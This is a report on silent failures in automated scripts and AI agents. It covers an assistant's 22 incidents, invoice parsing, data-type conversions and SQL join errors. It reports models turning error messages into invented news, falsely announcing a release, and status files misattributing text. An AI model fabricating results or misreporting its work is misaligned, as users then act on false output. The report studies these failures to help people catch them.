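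In some products, a working task is sometimes silent by design. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a completed run may post no update and that monitoring tasks notify the user only of a relevant change. A task may also pause because it is inactive, needs approval or belongs to a deleted chat. Someone who asked ChatGPT to watch for a price rise and has heard nothing for a month can't tell from the silence whether the price hasn't risen or the task has paused.

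OpenAI's *Automations*, the guide to scheduled jobs in its coding agent Codex, describes an inbox for findings and automatic archiving of runs that have nothing to report. Under the most restrictive settings, any step that needs the network fails, so a price watcher might have nothing to report because it never reached the website. OpenAI advises users to try the prompt by hand and review the first few outputs, which would catch a job that was wrong from the start but not one that breaks months later.

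Microsoft describes a dashboard for agents' tasks that counts completed executions and shows when each task last ran and will next run. Those run times would have looked normal to the importer on 29 June.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such failures over time. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant uses models from eight providers and has about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect notes, write digests and send them through messaging apps. It has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, far more than an end user's script would normally have.

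Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents. Each had reached the live system, had gone on for a while with every automated indicator green, and had ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script on macOS, and it stayed off for 7 days |
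| B: Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and used a fallback for 5 days |
| C: Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up free quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| D: Fabrication from errors | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| E: Forgotten steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

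The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent happened to write notes to a file whose name the system reserved for a special function. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a code word, which another component removed before delivery. The user received no replies, although each component worked as intended.

In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. Wu investigated six other explanations before finding this cause. The diagnostic tools had no access either, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu observes that the failures that went unnoticed longest came from untested boundaries between components, such as the one between a program and the operating system's permissions, rather than from complicated code.

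A person looking at the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The tests found almost none, but Wu acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, since a problem caught by a test would not have become a silent incident.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the configuration checks worked. The checks that existed before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the incidents, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident, and in 13 cases these would block at least half of future failures of the same class. Wu concludes that such audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

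The contrast is weaker than it looks. The 0% has the same selection bias as the result for the tests, because incidents the checks prevented never entered the sample. The 87% is Wu's assessment of Wu's own repairs. Still, people plausibly write checks mainly for problems they have already had, and an owner who has never had a stale exchange rate is unlikely to check for one.

The study covers one system, one operator and eight weeks, and Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The study omits failures that were still undetected in June, so the true delays may be longer. The 70% figure probably depends on an unusually attentive user. Wu sets aside half an hour a week just to read the assistant's output, and few people would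 do that for a script they made to save time.

### How an error becomes a story

Wu considers class D the most dangerous. If the step that reads the café's invoices fails and passes on the words "403 Forbidden" instead of an amount, a script that tries to add this to the total will crash, but a language model accepts any text. Asked to summarise the week's invoices, it might fluently report that the supplier has restricted the café's account, which never happened, and the owner would see no error message.

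In one of Wu's cases, a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to a language model to fail. The program's logging function wrote error messages to the same channel as its results, so the next step stored them as data. Another model, asked to find interesting connections in this material, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent it out as a routine digest. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent the error messages to a separate channel.

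In another case, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as though it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded to the alert and told the user to change the computer's security settings. A third model received a list of research papers related to the user's project and falsely announced that the project had been publicly released.

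Four incidents on one computer show that this can happen, but they can't establish how common it is. As a rough comparison, Li and colleagues found that models invented a figure in 12% of cases after the silent failures in their experiment.

In Wu's remaining case, the language model behind a weekly review failed, and a simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings. The script also recorded in the status file that the model had written the text. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

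## Misread documents and values changed on import

A script can also fetch the right document on the right day and misread it. The American importer's Italian supplier sends its invoices as PDFs, and an agent has written a script that turns each one into rows of a table. In Italian, a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks decimals. One invoice looks like this:

| Code | Item | Quantity | Discount (%) | Unit price (€) | Amount (€) |
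|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00417 | Brackets | 1.250 | | 0,40 | 500,00 |
| 00532 | Chairs | 24 | | 95,00 | 2.280,00 |
| 00608 | Tables | 6 | 10 | 450,00 | 2.430,00 |
| | Subtotal | | | | 5.210,00 |
| | Transport | | | | 190,00 |
| | Total | | | | 5.400,00 |

The invoice bears the date 03/04/2026, which means 3 April, and payment is due after 30 days.

### From the page to the table

Many PDFs have a text layer, which holds the characters and their positions on the page. A plain scan is only a picture, so software has to recognise the characters in it, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). If OCR misreads 24 chairs as 21, the result still looks plausible. A text layer can contain the same mistake, because many scanners create one with their own OCR.

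The software then puts the text in reading order. Suppose the top of the invoice has two boxes side by side, one for this delivery and one for the importer's account. Software that reads straight across both can attach the label "Amount due" to the €1,900 still owed on an earlier invoice.

Next, it has to find the table and identify which rows are items. If it counts the subtotal as a fourth item, the goods appear to cost €10,420 instead of €5,210.

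Each value must also go into the right cell. The discount cell for the chairs is empty, and if the software skips it, the values to its right move one column left. The chairs then have a discount of 95% and a unit price of €2,280. A script that recalculates the amount gets 24 × 2,280 × 0.05, or €2,736, which is close enough to the true €2,280 to look reasonable. Merged headers cause similar errors. If "Price" spans the last two columns, a script may take the first and record €95 as the cost of all 24 chairs.

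If a document lists 24 chairs with a raised 1 after the number, pointing to a footnote about the delivery, software that ignores the raised position reads 241 chairs. If a rubber stamp covers the transport charge, a model may fill in €150 because that is a common charge. In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a benchmark of degraded document images, one model reported values that the image did not contain.

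*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 240 types of error made by parsers, which are programs that turn documents into text and tables. It classes 87 as critical because they can mislead a reader, including skipped empty cells and footnote marks joined to numbers. A missing value counts as less serious if its caption is still there, since the reader can see the gap. Losing a strikethrough is critical because a cancelled fee then looks current. Scripts can also lose strikethroughs when they process spreadsheets.

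### Three conversions that raise no error

After the software reads a cell correctly, the script still has to convert the text to a number, a date or a code. By default, pandas reads numbers using English punctuation, so "1.250" becomes 1.25. An order for 1,250 brackets at €0.40 each then comes to €0.50 instead of €500. The unit price "0,40" stays as text, so multiplying by it raises an error. An agent that sees this error may fix the price column but leave the quantities wrong.

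*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that handles both decimal points and decimal commas. It treats a full stop or comma as the decimal mark only if one or two digits follow it, so "1.250" becomes 1,250 and "0,40" becomes 0.4. But it would also turn a weight of 1.250 kg into 1,250 kg. The characters alone don't show which value is meant, so the script also needs the supplier's convention or the meaning of the column.

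A program set to US date order reads 03/04/2026, meant as 3 April, as 4 March. If payment is due 30 days after the date on the document, the program calculates a due date of 3 April instead of 3 May. Both orders give a valid date on the 144 days of the year when the day number is 12 or lower. The two readings agree on 12 of those days, such as 5 May. On the other 132, or 36% of the year, the wrong order produces a wrong but valid date. On the remaining days, such as 25/04/2026, the month-first reading is impossible. Some programs then raise an error, while others read that one value day-first and leave a column with mixed date orders.

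The product code "00417" contains only digits, so pandas stores it as 417, which no longer matches "00417" in the importer's stock list. Converting the number back to text does not restore the zeros. The script has to read the column as text from the start.

### Gene names that became dates

Spreadsheets convert values in the same way, and biologists have measured how often the changes go unnoticed. Excel converts the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar. It converts the identifier 2310009E13 to 2.31E+19 because the identifier looks like a number in scientific notation.

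Researchers first reported in 2004 that Excel can change gene names. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016) scanned 35,175 Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, and opened every suspicious file to confirm the errors. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) were affected, with errors in 987 files. In 166 of those files, no other column identified the genes, so readers could not recover the original names. Some errors were in the first few rows, which suggests that nobody had checked the files properly.

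The publicity did not reduce the error rate. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found affected files in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%, and the share stayed about the same after 2016. The figure is higher than the earlier one partly because they searched many more journals and also detected gene names that had been converted to dates and then to numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so if someone reformats the cell for 2 September 2016 as a number, it shows 42615, and the gene name is even harder to recognise. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such names, found date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022.

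The conversion can also depend on language settings. Abeysooriya and colleagues found that the gene name AGO2 had become "Aug-02", probably because Excel was set to a language such as Italian, in which August is "agosto".

The committee that names human genes eventually changed some of the names, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1. Someone importing a supplier's data usually can't get the products renumbered. Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend setting the type of each column on import, then sorting the column of gene names to bring any dates and numbers to the top. They also prefer scripts to spreadsheets because Python does not turn gene names into dates, but scripts can make other conversions, as in the "00417" example.

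### Plausible text that is not on the page

Traditional OCR relies mainly on the shapes of characters. It might read 10.80 as "1O.8O", with the letter O in place of the zeros, and converting that to a number would fail visibly. Vision-language models, which generate text from images, also use learned patterns of which text is likely, so their errors are more often real words or correctly formatted numbers.

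In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models transcribe altered text as printed, using 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters but kept the pages legible. In one version, they shuffled the middle letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and a faithful transcription had to keep the scrambled spelling. On the English pages, traditional OCR never restored an original word. The vision-language model olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.6% of the scrambled words, and Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.4%.

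On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B also made 7.3 times as many errors on the untouched words as it did on clean pages. However, Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words, so a vision-language model can transcribe faithfully. The experiment tested words rather than amounts, but surnames and product codes, like the scrambled words, are hard to predict from context. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Ancient Greek and Arabic books, where all five vision-language models departed from the altered text more than traditional OCR did.

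Older software is not necessarily the better choice overall. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with traditional systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.7% of characters wrong and the best traditional system got 5.7% wrong. The vision-language model's mean error rate was much higher, at 11.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

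Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the text is plausible but has no support in the image. Mistaking a blurred "e" for a "c" does not count. The models hallucinated even though the general-purpose ones had instructions not to correct or invent anything. Replacing one person's name with another changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the error rate.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues report an extreme case. They trained a small model on synthetic bank cheques all dated 2024, then gave it 400 cheques in an unfamiliar Indian style. It returned the date "06/05/2024" for every one. A check for valid dates would have accepted all 400 answers.

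### What the accuracy figures count

Software that misreads only the first digit of the total on a 2,000-character page has still read 99.95% of the characters correctly. Doulcet and colleagues found a similar problem in an older measure of text accuracy. One parser had invented a table of percentages, yet its output scored 98.6 out of 100, the same as a correct version. On their own measure, designed to deduct at least ten points for a critical error, the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the correct version scored 100.

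Other studies score individual values. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial tool correctly extracted 94% of invoice fields and 91% of line-item fields. *FinCriticalED* (2025) measures how many facts models preserve from financial documents, and identifies digits, decimal points, signs and units as the most error-prone elements. GPT-5 preserved only 66.8% of numerical facts, while GLM-OCR, a specialised model, preserved 96.9% of facts of all types.

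A model can score well on individual fields and still get most documents wrong. On 750 synthetic cheques, Patel and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.909 for GPT-4.1 across the four fields, but it got all four right on only 45.4% of the cheques. Dates were the hardest field, because the model often returned several when only one was correct. After training on about 3,000 similar cheques, the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B got all four fields right on 88.9% of the 750. The commercial models tested are well behind current ones.

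Many tools already score above 95% on existing extraction benchmarks, which typically score each value separately, as *ExtractBench* (2026) does. For its successor, *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore generated 100 long or complicated documents and made them harder until few test systems could extract them perfectly. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the documents without any error.

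*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 questions about professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. As in GDP.xlsx, an answer passed only if it met every criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate, at 30.7%, and three models had a pass rate of 2%. The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. In a question about staff benefits, for instance, one model found the right band for the employee's length of service but gave figures that were not in it.

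| Source | Unit of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gardella and colleagues | Characters | 1.7% wrong on the median page |
| *Invoice Information Extraction* | Fields | 94% right |
| *FinCriticalED* | Financial facts | 96.9% right (GLM-OCR) |
| Doulcet and colleagues | Pages, with deductions for serious errors | 90.1 out of 100 for the best parser |
| Patel and colleagues | Cheques with all four fields right | 88.9% after training |
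| Zhang and colleagues | Documents with no wrong value | 61% |
| Garre and colleagues, GDP.pdf | Answers that meet every criterion | 30.7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because both the documents and the units differ. GDP.pdf includes only questions that at least two leading models had already got wrong, and the models had no tools, so an ordinary invoice should be far easier. Doulcet, Zhang and their colleagues work at LlamaIndex, whose own parser came first in *ParseBench-2*. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compared 58 models and found errors even on clean pages. On one such page, a model left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores.

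### How errors add up over 40 fields

An invoice with a few more lines than the importer's easily has 40 fields. If software reads each field correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it reads the whole invoice correctly with probability p⁴⁰:

| Fields read correctly | Wrong fields per invoice, on average | Invoices with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
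| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

If the software reads each field with 99% accuracy, someone who receives one invoice a week would have about 17 invoices a year with at least one misread field. To get 95% of invoices entirely right, the software could misread only about one field in 780.

In practice, errors cluster, because a shifted column spoils many cells at once and a bad scan produces more errors than a clean one. For the same average accuracy, more invoices are therefore error-free than the table suggests, but those with errors have more of them. A wrong digit in the supplier's account number also matters more than a typo in the street name, which is harmless if the importer pays electronically.

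### When the scan itself is wrong

An owner can check the extracted table against the PDF, but this works only if the PDF matches the paper. In 2013, Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that some Xerox machines replaced digits in scanned pages, even with OCR switched off. To save space, the machines cut each page into small image segments, stored similar ones only once and reused the stored copy. If the software matched a 6 to a stored 8, a crisp 8 appeared where the paper had a 6.

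Kriesel noticed the fault on a building plan, where a room labelled about 14 square metres was much larger than the 22-square-metre room next to it. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, scanning had changed one figure from 21.11 to 14.13. In a scanned cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because the column was in ascending order.

Xerox at first recommended its factory settings. A correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reported Xerox's statement that photocopies were unaffected and that users would have to change two settings to see the fault. Kriesel then reproduced the fault with the recommended compression and a higher resolution than the factory setting, and Xerox confirmed a software bug. The bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of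 machines. Xerox began releasing patches that August, but Kriesel points out that it had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines still had the fault.

### Checking an invoice against itself

Kriesel's discoveries depended on how the numbers related to each other. An invoice has more such relations than most documents because it includes results that a script can recalculate. For each line, quantity times unit price, less any discount, should equal the amount. These amounts should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus transport should equal the total. On a domestic invoice, net plus tax should equal gross, allowing for small rounding differences.

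These checks would catch most of the errors in the importer's invoice. With 1.25 brackets, the first line comes to €0.50 instead of the printed €500. With 241 chairs, the second comes to €22,895 instead of €2,280. Counting the subtotal as an item doubles the sum of the lines, and an invented transport charge of €150 leaves the total €40 short. The line check is needed as well as the sum because, if the software misreads the quantity as 21 chairs but reads the amounts correctly, they still add up to €5,400. Only multiplying 21 by €95 reveals the mistake.

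Comparing the total with the sum of the extracted lines works only if the script reads the total from the page. If it calculates the total from those lines, the two will always agree. Such a check could also miss errors if the model knows the rule. Jin and colleagues told their models in the prompt that the gross amount equals net plus tax, then used the same equation as a check. A model that could not read one of the three amounts might calculate it from the other two, and the check would pass even if the model had misread those two.

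Checking an invoice's arithmetic won't detect swapped product names. If "Chairs" and "Tables" swap rows, the importer seems to have bought 24 tables at €95 and six chairs at €450 less 10%. Every line and the total are still arithmetically correct, but the stock records are wrong. The check also passes if the script records all the euro amounts as dollars, or misreads the invoice date or a product code.

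Jin and colleagues found that rules like these added little to their system for judging whether an extracted value was right, because most errors in their test documents were well-formed values. In one case, a model returned a document's print date instead of its issue date. Their system also searches for each extracted value in a separate OCR reading of the page and treats its absence as a strong sign of an error. This check could catch an invented transport charge, but not a unit price in the discount column, since the 95 is on the page.

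The importer can work out the date order from the supplier's earlier invoices. One dated 25/03/2026 shows that this supplier writes the day first, and the script can apply that order to every later invoice.

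## Wrong joins, filters and definitions

Even if the café script collects all 240 products and reads every invoice correctly, it still has to match prices to order lines, pick out last week's orders and add up the right amounts. Mistakes in these steps turn correct data into a wrong total without causing an error message.

### What each type of join keeps

The script matches the order sheet to the price list on the product code. An inner join keeps only rows that have a match in the other table, so it drops any order whose code isn't in the price list. An outer join also keeps unmatched rows, from one table or both, and leaves the missing values blank.

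*Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) gives an example with two tables of three rows each, which should combine by country and year into three complete rows. The country columns have no value in common, as could happen if one table had "USA" and the other "United States". The four usual joins then give four different results, none with a warning:

| Join | Rows it keeps | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
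| Inner | Only matched rows | 0 rows |
| Left outer | All rows of the first table | 3 rows, with the second table's values blank |
| Right outer | All rows of the second table | 3 rows, with the first table's values blank |
| Full outer | All rows of both tables | 6 rows, each half blank |

The problem is easy to see in this example because nothing matches. If only a few rows fail to match, an inner join returns a slightly shorter table with no gaps. An agent in one of Yan and colleagues' examples lost a whole year of data this way. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that build data pipelines, describes inner joins that excluded valid rows and full outer joins that created spurious combinations.

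### 300 order lines and 300 rows

Joins can also repeat rows. If a key value appears m times in one table and n times in the other, an inner join returns m × n rows for it. Three order lines for oat milk joined to one price list entry correctly give three rows. If the supplier lists oat milk twice, once under "Milk" and once under "Special offers", the join returns six.

Suppose 30 of the café's 300 order lines are for products that the supplier lists twice, at the same price each time. Another 30 lines match nothing, perhaps because their codes have lost their leading zeros. The other 240 lines match one entry each:

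| Order lines | Matches per line | Rows after an inner join | True cost | Cost in the script's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 240 | £3,400 | £3,400 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | £300 | £600 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | £620 | £0 |
| **300** | | **300** | **£4,320** | **£4,000** |

The script starts with 300 order lines and ends with 300 rows, so comparing row counts doesn't reveal the error. But the total is £320 too low because the join dropped £620 of orders and counted another £300 twice. If those two amounts had been equal, the total would have been right by accident.

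A left outer join would keep the 30 unmatched lines and return 330 rows, which might make someone suspicious. The total would still be £4,000, because pandas skips blank values by default when it sums a column.

Two checks on the product codes reveal the problem. The first checks that each code appears only once in the price list. Codes may repeat in the order sheet, since the café can order the same product several times. The second checks that every code in the order sheet also appears in the price list. Each check finds 30 affected order lines. Both are necessary, because an owner who removed only the duplicates would get £3,700, which is further from the true cost than £4,000.

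When joining tables, pandas matches blank codes with each other, but SQL, the standard language for querying databases, normally doesn't. In pandas, joining five order lines without a code to four price entries without a code would therefore produce 20 meaningless rows.

### Joins that repeat amounts

A join without a key pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent joined two top-five rankings this way and produced 25 rows. The task required five rows, each pairing the two entries with the same rank. The agent's table contained those five rows and 20 wrong ones, and nothing in its format distinguished them. Joining the tables on rank fixes the error.

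Anyone who knows that the answer should have five rows will notice if it has 25. The mistake is harder to see if the script then adds up a column and reports only the total.

A join can repeat amounts even when the key is right. Suppose an invoice covers ten order lines and has a delivery charge of £12. If the script joins the order lines to the invoices on the invoice number, the £12 appears in all ten rows, and adding up the delivery charges gives £120. Both key checks pass, because each invoice appears once in the invoice table and every order line has an invoice.

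Database designers call this a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (2026) analyses it using the grain of a table, meaning what one row stands for. In its example, one table has sales by customer, date and channel, and another has sales by customer, date and product. Joining them on customer and date gives a row for every combination of channel and product. If a customer bought three products through two channels in one day, the join gives six rows, in which each channel's sales appear three times and each product's sales twice.

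A program can detect a fan trap before it processes any data, using only the tables' grains and the join key. Aggregating before joining avoids the trap. The café script should first add up the order lines of each invoice, then join one row per invoice to the delivery charges.

### Keys that match the wrong thing

Two columns can share a name and mean different things. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of an identifier column that holds account numbers in one table and service identifiers in another. In the café example, "code" might be the supplier's number in the price list and the café's own number in the order sheet. If both run from 1 to 240, every code is unique and every order line matches a price, so the two key checks pass. But if the café's number 17 is oat milk and the supplier's number 17 is a box of napkins, the oat milk gets the price of the napkins.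 Comparing the product names in the matched rows would reveal the error.

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, describe a real case of a wrong key. They studied text-to-SQL systems, in which a language model turns a question into a database query. One question, from a benchmark called BIRD, asked how many of the clients who had opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch were women. The generated query had three mistakes:

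- It searched for "jesenik", but the database has "Jesenik" with a capital J.
- It searched for the gender "Female", but the database uses "F".
- It matched client numbers to account numbers, which are unrelated.

The query returned 0. With both filters repaired, it returned 23. The benchmark's answer is 26, which comes from linking the clients directly to the district.

A bank manager would probably question the 0 but might well accept 23. The query paired client 100 with account 100, whoever owned it, so it counted women whose client number happened to match the number of a Jesenik account. The 23 women it counted may include few of the actual 26. The total was probably close because the query still matched each Jesenik account with an arbitrary client, and about half of all clients are women.

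Fixing the filters made the result more plausible, but the query was still wrong. An agent that keeps fixing its query until the answer looks reasonable could stop at 23.

### Wrong filters

A filter keeps the rows that meet a condition. *BI-Agent and BI-Bench* (2026), which classifies the errors of data-analysis agents, lists several filter errors: selecting the wrong subset, leaving out a condition, adding an unnecessary condition and using the wrong time range.

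Time ranges are easy to get slightly wrong. On Monday 15 June, the café script should count orders from 8 to 14 June. If the order sheet records times as well as dates, a filter for orders "up to 14 June" may exclude almost all of Sunday's orders, because many programs read "14 June" as midnight at the start of that day. If a café rarely orders on Sundays, its total would still be right in most weeks.

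People write wrong filters too. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports several in the reference queries of Spider-Realistic, a text-to-SQL benchmark. One query looked up a student's phone number under "timmothy" and "ward", but the database capitalizes both names, so the query found nothing. Another was supposed to return the weight of the youngest dog but didn't filter for dogs, so it could return the weight of a cat.

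A related mistake is comparing numbers stored as text. One reference query, meant to find the car model that saves the most gasoline, sorted miles per gallon alphabetically and returned a Citroën instead of a Mazda. Alphabetically, 9.50 comes after 10.80 because 9 comes after 1. A café script that stored its prices as text could report the wrong product as the most expensive.

A filter can also go wrong when it depends on a lookup that returns more than one value. Gong and colleagues give the example of a query that finds the badges of a website user called Pierre by looking up his user number and selecting the badges with that number. If several users are called Pierre, some database systems stop with an error, but SQLite, which is widely used, takes the first number and leaves out the other users' badges.

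### Wrong groups and averages

After filtering, a script usually aggregates the rows, for example by adding them up, counting them or averaging them. It can use the wrong function or divide by the wrong number. If the café buys 10 cartons of milk at £2 and 90 at £1, a script that averages the two prices gives £1.50, but the café paid an average of £1.10 per carton.

The script may also group its calculations by product, supplier or week, which requires a column that identifies each group. Names are a common choice, but they are unreliable because different items can share one. If the supplier sells a one-litre carton and a small carton under the name "Oat milk", grouping by name merges them. One of the faulty reference queries in Spider-Realistic looked for students with both a cat and a dog by comparing first names. It would have counted a match if one student had a cat and another student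 with the same first name had a dog.

Too many grouping columns cause the opposite problem. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a query was meant to list the five cities with the lowest total school enrolment. It grouped the schools by enrolment figure as well as city, so it ranked something close to individual schools. The output was a list of cities, as requested, but a big city with one tiny school could appear in it.

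### Wrong definitions

A query can have the right joins, filters and groups and still measure the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues give the example of a request for last quarter's total sales from a table with separate columns for gross and net sales, where either column gives a believable total.

Dates and times cause similar confusion. *M3* (2025), which presents a system for querying clinical records in plain language, tested two models on 100 questions. For ten of them, at least one model gave a wrong answer. One reference query calculated from the time of entry, but both models used the time of exit. In another case, the models counted 41 and 40 patients where the reference query counted eight. Most of the errors came from ambiguous questions, including all three that both models got wrong.

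*SpotIt* (2025) examines a query generated to answer a question about the diagnosis patients received when they first came to hospital. The patient and examination tables each had a column of genuine diagnoses, but the query could return a diagnosis from a later visit.

Ties are a less obvious problem of definition. If the café ordered 40 cartons of oat milk and 40 bags of sugar last week, "our most-ordered product" has two answers. A query that sorts products by quantity and keeps only the first row returns only one of them, and the choice may be arbitrary.

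Researchers disagree about whether omitting ties is an error. Chen, Song and Li (2026), in *TAHOE*, give a "top product" query limited to one row as an example of a semantic error, because the user wanted to see ties. *SpotIt* attributes a similar case, with two top-scoring comments, mainly to the ambiguous question, and Liu and colleagues also treat ties as something the question leaves open. The classification matters little to an owner, since a script can easily check for a tie and report it.

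### Which mistakes are most common

Liu and colleagues offer one of the few detailed breakdowns. They had four specialist text-to-SQL models answer the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, and ran each query on many versions of the database to see whether it agreed with the reference query. An AI reviewer then examined 742 distinct queries that had failed this test. It judged 288 of them to be semantic errors, meaning that they answered the question wrongly, and gave each a single error type:

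| What was wrong | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 129 | 44.8% |
| Join | 44 | 15.3% |
| Aggregate (such as a count instead of a sum) | 31 | 10.8% |
| Grouping | 30 | 10.4% |
| Set operation (such as items in both of two lists) | 26 | 9.0% |
| Ordering or limit | 19 | 6.6% |
| Projection (which columns to return) | 9 | 3.1% |

The breakdown covers distinct wrong queries, so it does not show how often each mistake occurs in practice. The reviewer attributed most of the other 454 queries to ambiguous questions or suspected faults in the reference queries, so the table leaves out many mistakes of definition. Human experts did not check the error types. The test also missed some errors. Experts judged that 15.1% of the answers it accepted from one model, and 17.7% from another, were wrong.

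Choosing one type per query also takes judgement. *BI-Agent and BI-Bench* notes that a wrong join can also show up as missing rows, so it asks for the earliest step whose correction would fix the result. The Jesenik query is hard to classify by that rule because its filters and its join both need repair.

Joins may cause a larger share of errors in end-user automations than in Spider-Realistic. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* that the Spider databases, on which Spider-Realistic is based, are mostly simple, with few tables and columns. Databases also usually record which columns link their tables. The café's order sheet and the supplier's website have no such record, so the agent has to guess how to link them.

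The prominence of filters fits Yan and colleagues' audit of one data-analysis agent, in which choosing the wrong scope or selection was the most common type of silent error. It affected 17.6% of the tasks for which the agent delivered an answer, while wrong transformations, which include faulty merges, affected 12.4%.

### Why the output looks right

In the café example, the final table doesn't contain the 30 dropped order lines, and each duplicated line has a real product and a real price. A column headed "sales" contains real sales whether they are gross or net. To find the mistake, the owner has to compare the output with the order sheet, the price list and the original request.

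Column headings are especially weak evidence that a result is correct. Estévez and colleagues tested 13 models on 110 questions about their astronomical database. On questions of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 returned exactly the right columns 72% of the time but exactly the right rows only 44%. The researchers explain that choosing columns mostly takes association, while getting the rows right requires several correct joins and filters at once. The pattern reversed on the hardest questions, with 49% for columns and 59% for rows.

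In the same tests, letting the model correct its own query fixed nearly all the errors that had stopped a query from running, apart from timeouts. It did not fix semantic errors, such as confusing two columns with similar names, for which the database gives no error message.

A wrong query can still return the right result on the data at hand. For instance, grouping products by name works until two products share a name. In Liu and colleagues' breakdown, 24 of the 30 queries with wrong groupings returned the expected result on the benchmark's standard database and failed only on other versions of it. The same was true of only three of the 44 wrong joins.

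An empty result is a much better warning. Gong and colleagues checked three text-to-SQL systems for query results that were empty or had a column of only zeros or only blanks. At least 98% of these results were wrong, but they made up only 37%, 13% and 7% of each system's wrong results, so most errors produced something that looked normal. The systems ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and newer models may make less obvious errors. An empty result is also less suspicious in everyday use than in a benchmark, where nearly every question has an answer.

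*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task to average a geomagnetic index from three files without column headings. The obvious code treats the first row of measurements as headings, merges the files on the wrong columns and produces a table 260 times too large, without raising an error. A rule limiting how much a merge could enlarge a table caught the problem. A person who saw only the final average might not have noticed it, because repeating every row equally often leaves an average unchanged.

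Smaller duplications don't stand out even in a total. If the 30 order lines with two matches were the café's only problem, the total would be £4,620 instead of £4,320, which is 7% too high. A café's costs can easily vary by that much from week to week.

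## How often clean runs return wrong results

Published rates of silent errors range from about 16% to 79%. The agents and tasks differ, but much of the spread arises because researchers divide the number of errors by different totals.

### Three rates from one audit

The data-analysis agent in the audit by Yan and colleagues is called DS-STAR. On 1,054 benchmark tasks, it made 405 silent errors and failed to deliver a result 84 times. The 405 silent errors give three different rates:

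| Denominator | Rate | Who needs this rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,054 tasks | 38.4% | Someone deciding whether to give the agent a job |
| The 970 tasks with a delivered result | 41.8% | Someone who has a result and wonders whether it is right |
| The 580 runs that scored zero | 69.8% | A developer who wants to know how many failures a crash alert would miss |

For a café owner who has just received a total, the 41.8% is the relevant figure, because the run delivered something. The 69.8% is the least useful to an owner, who doesn't know whether the run failed, though it sounds the most alarming. It also doesn't measure how reliable an agent is. If a script's only failure in 100 weeks is silent, 100% of its failures are silent, but 99 of its 100 totals are right.

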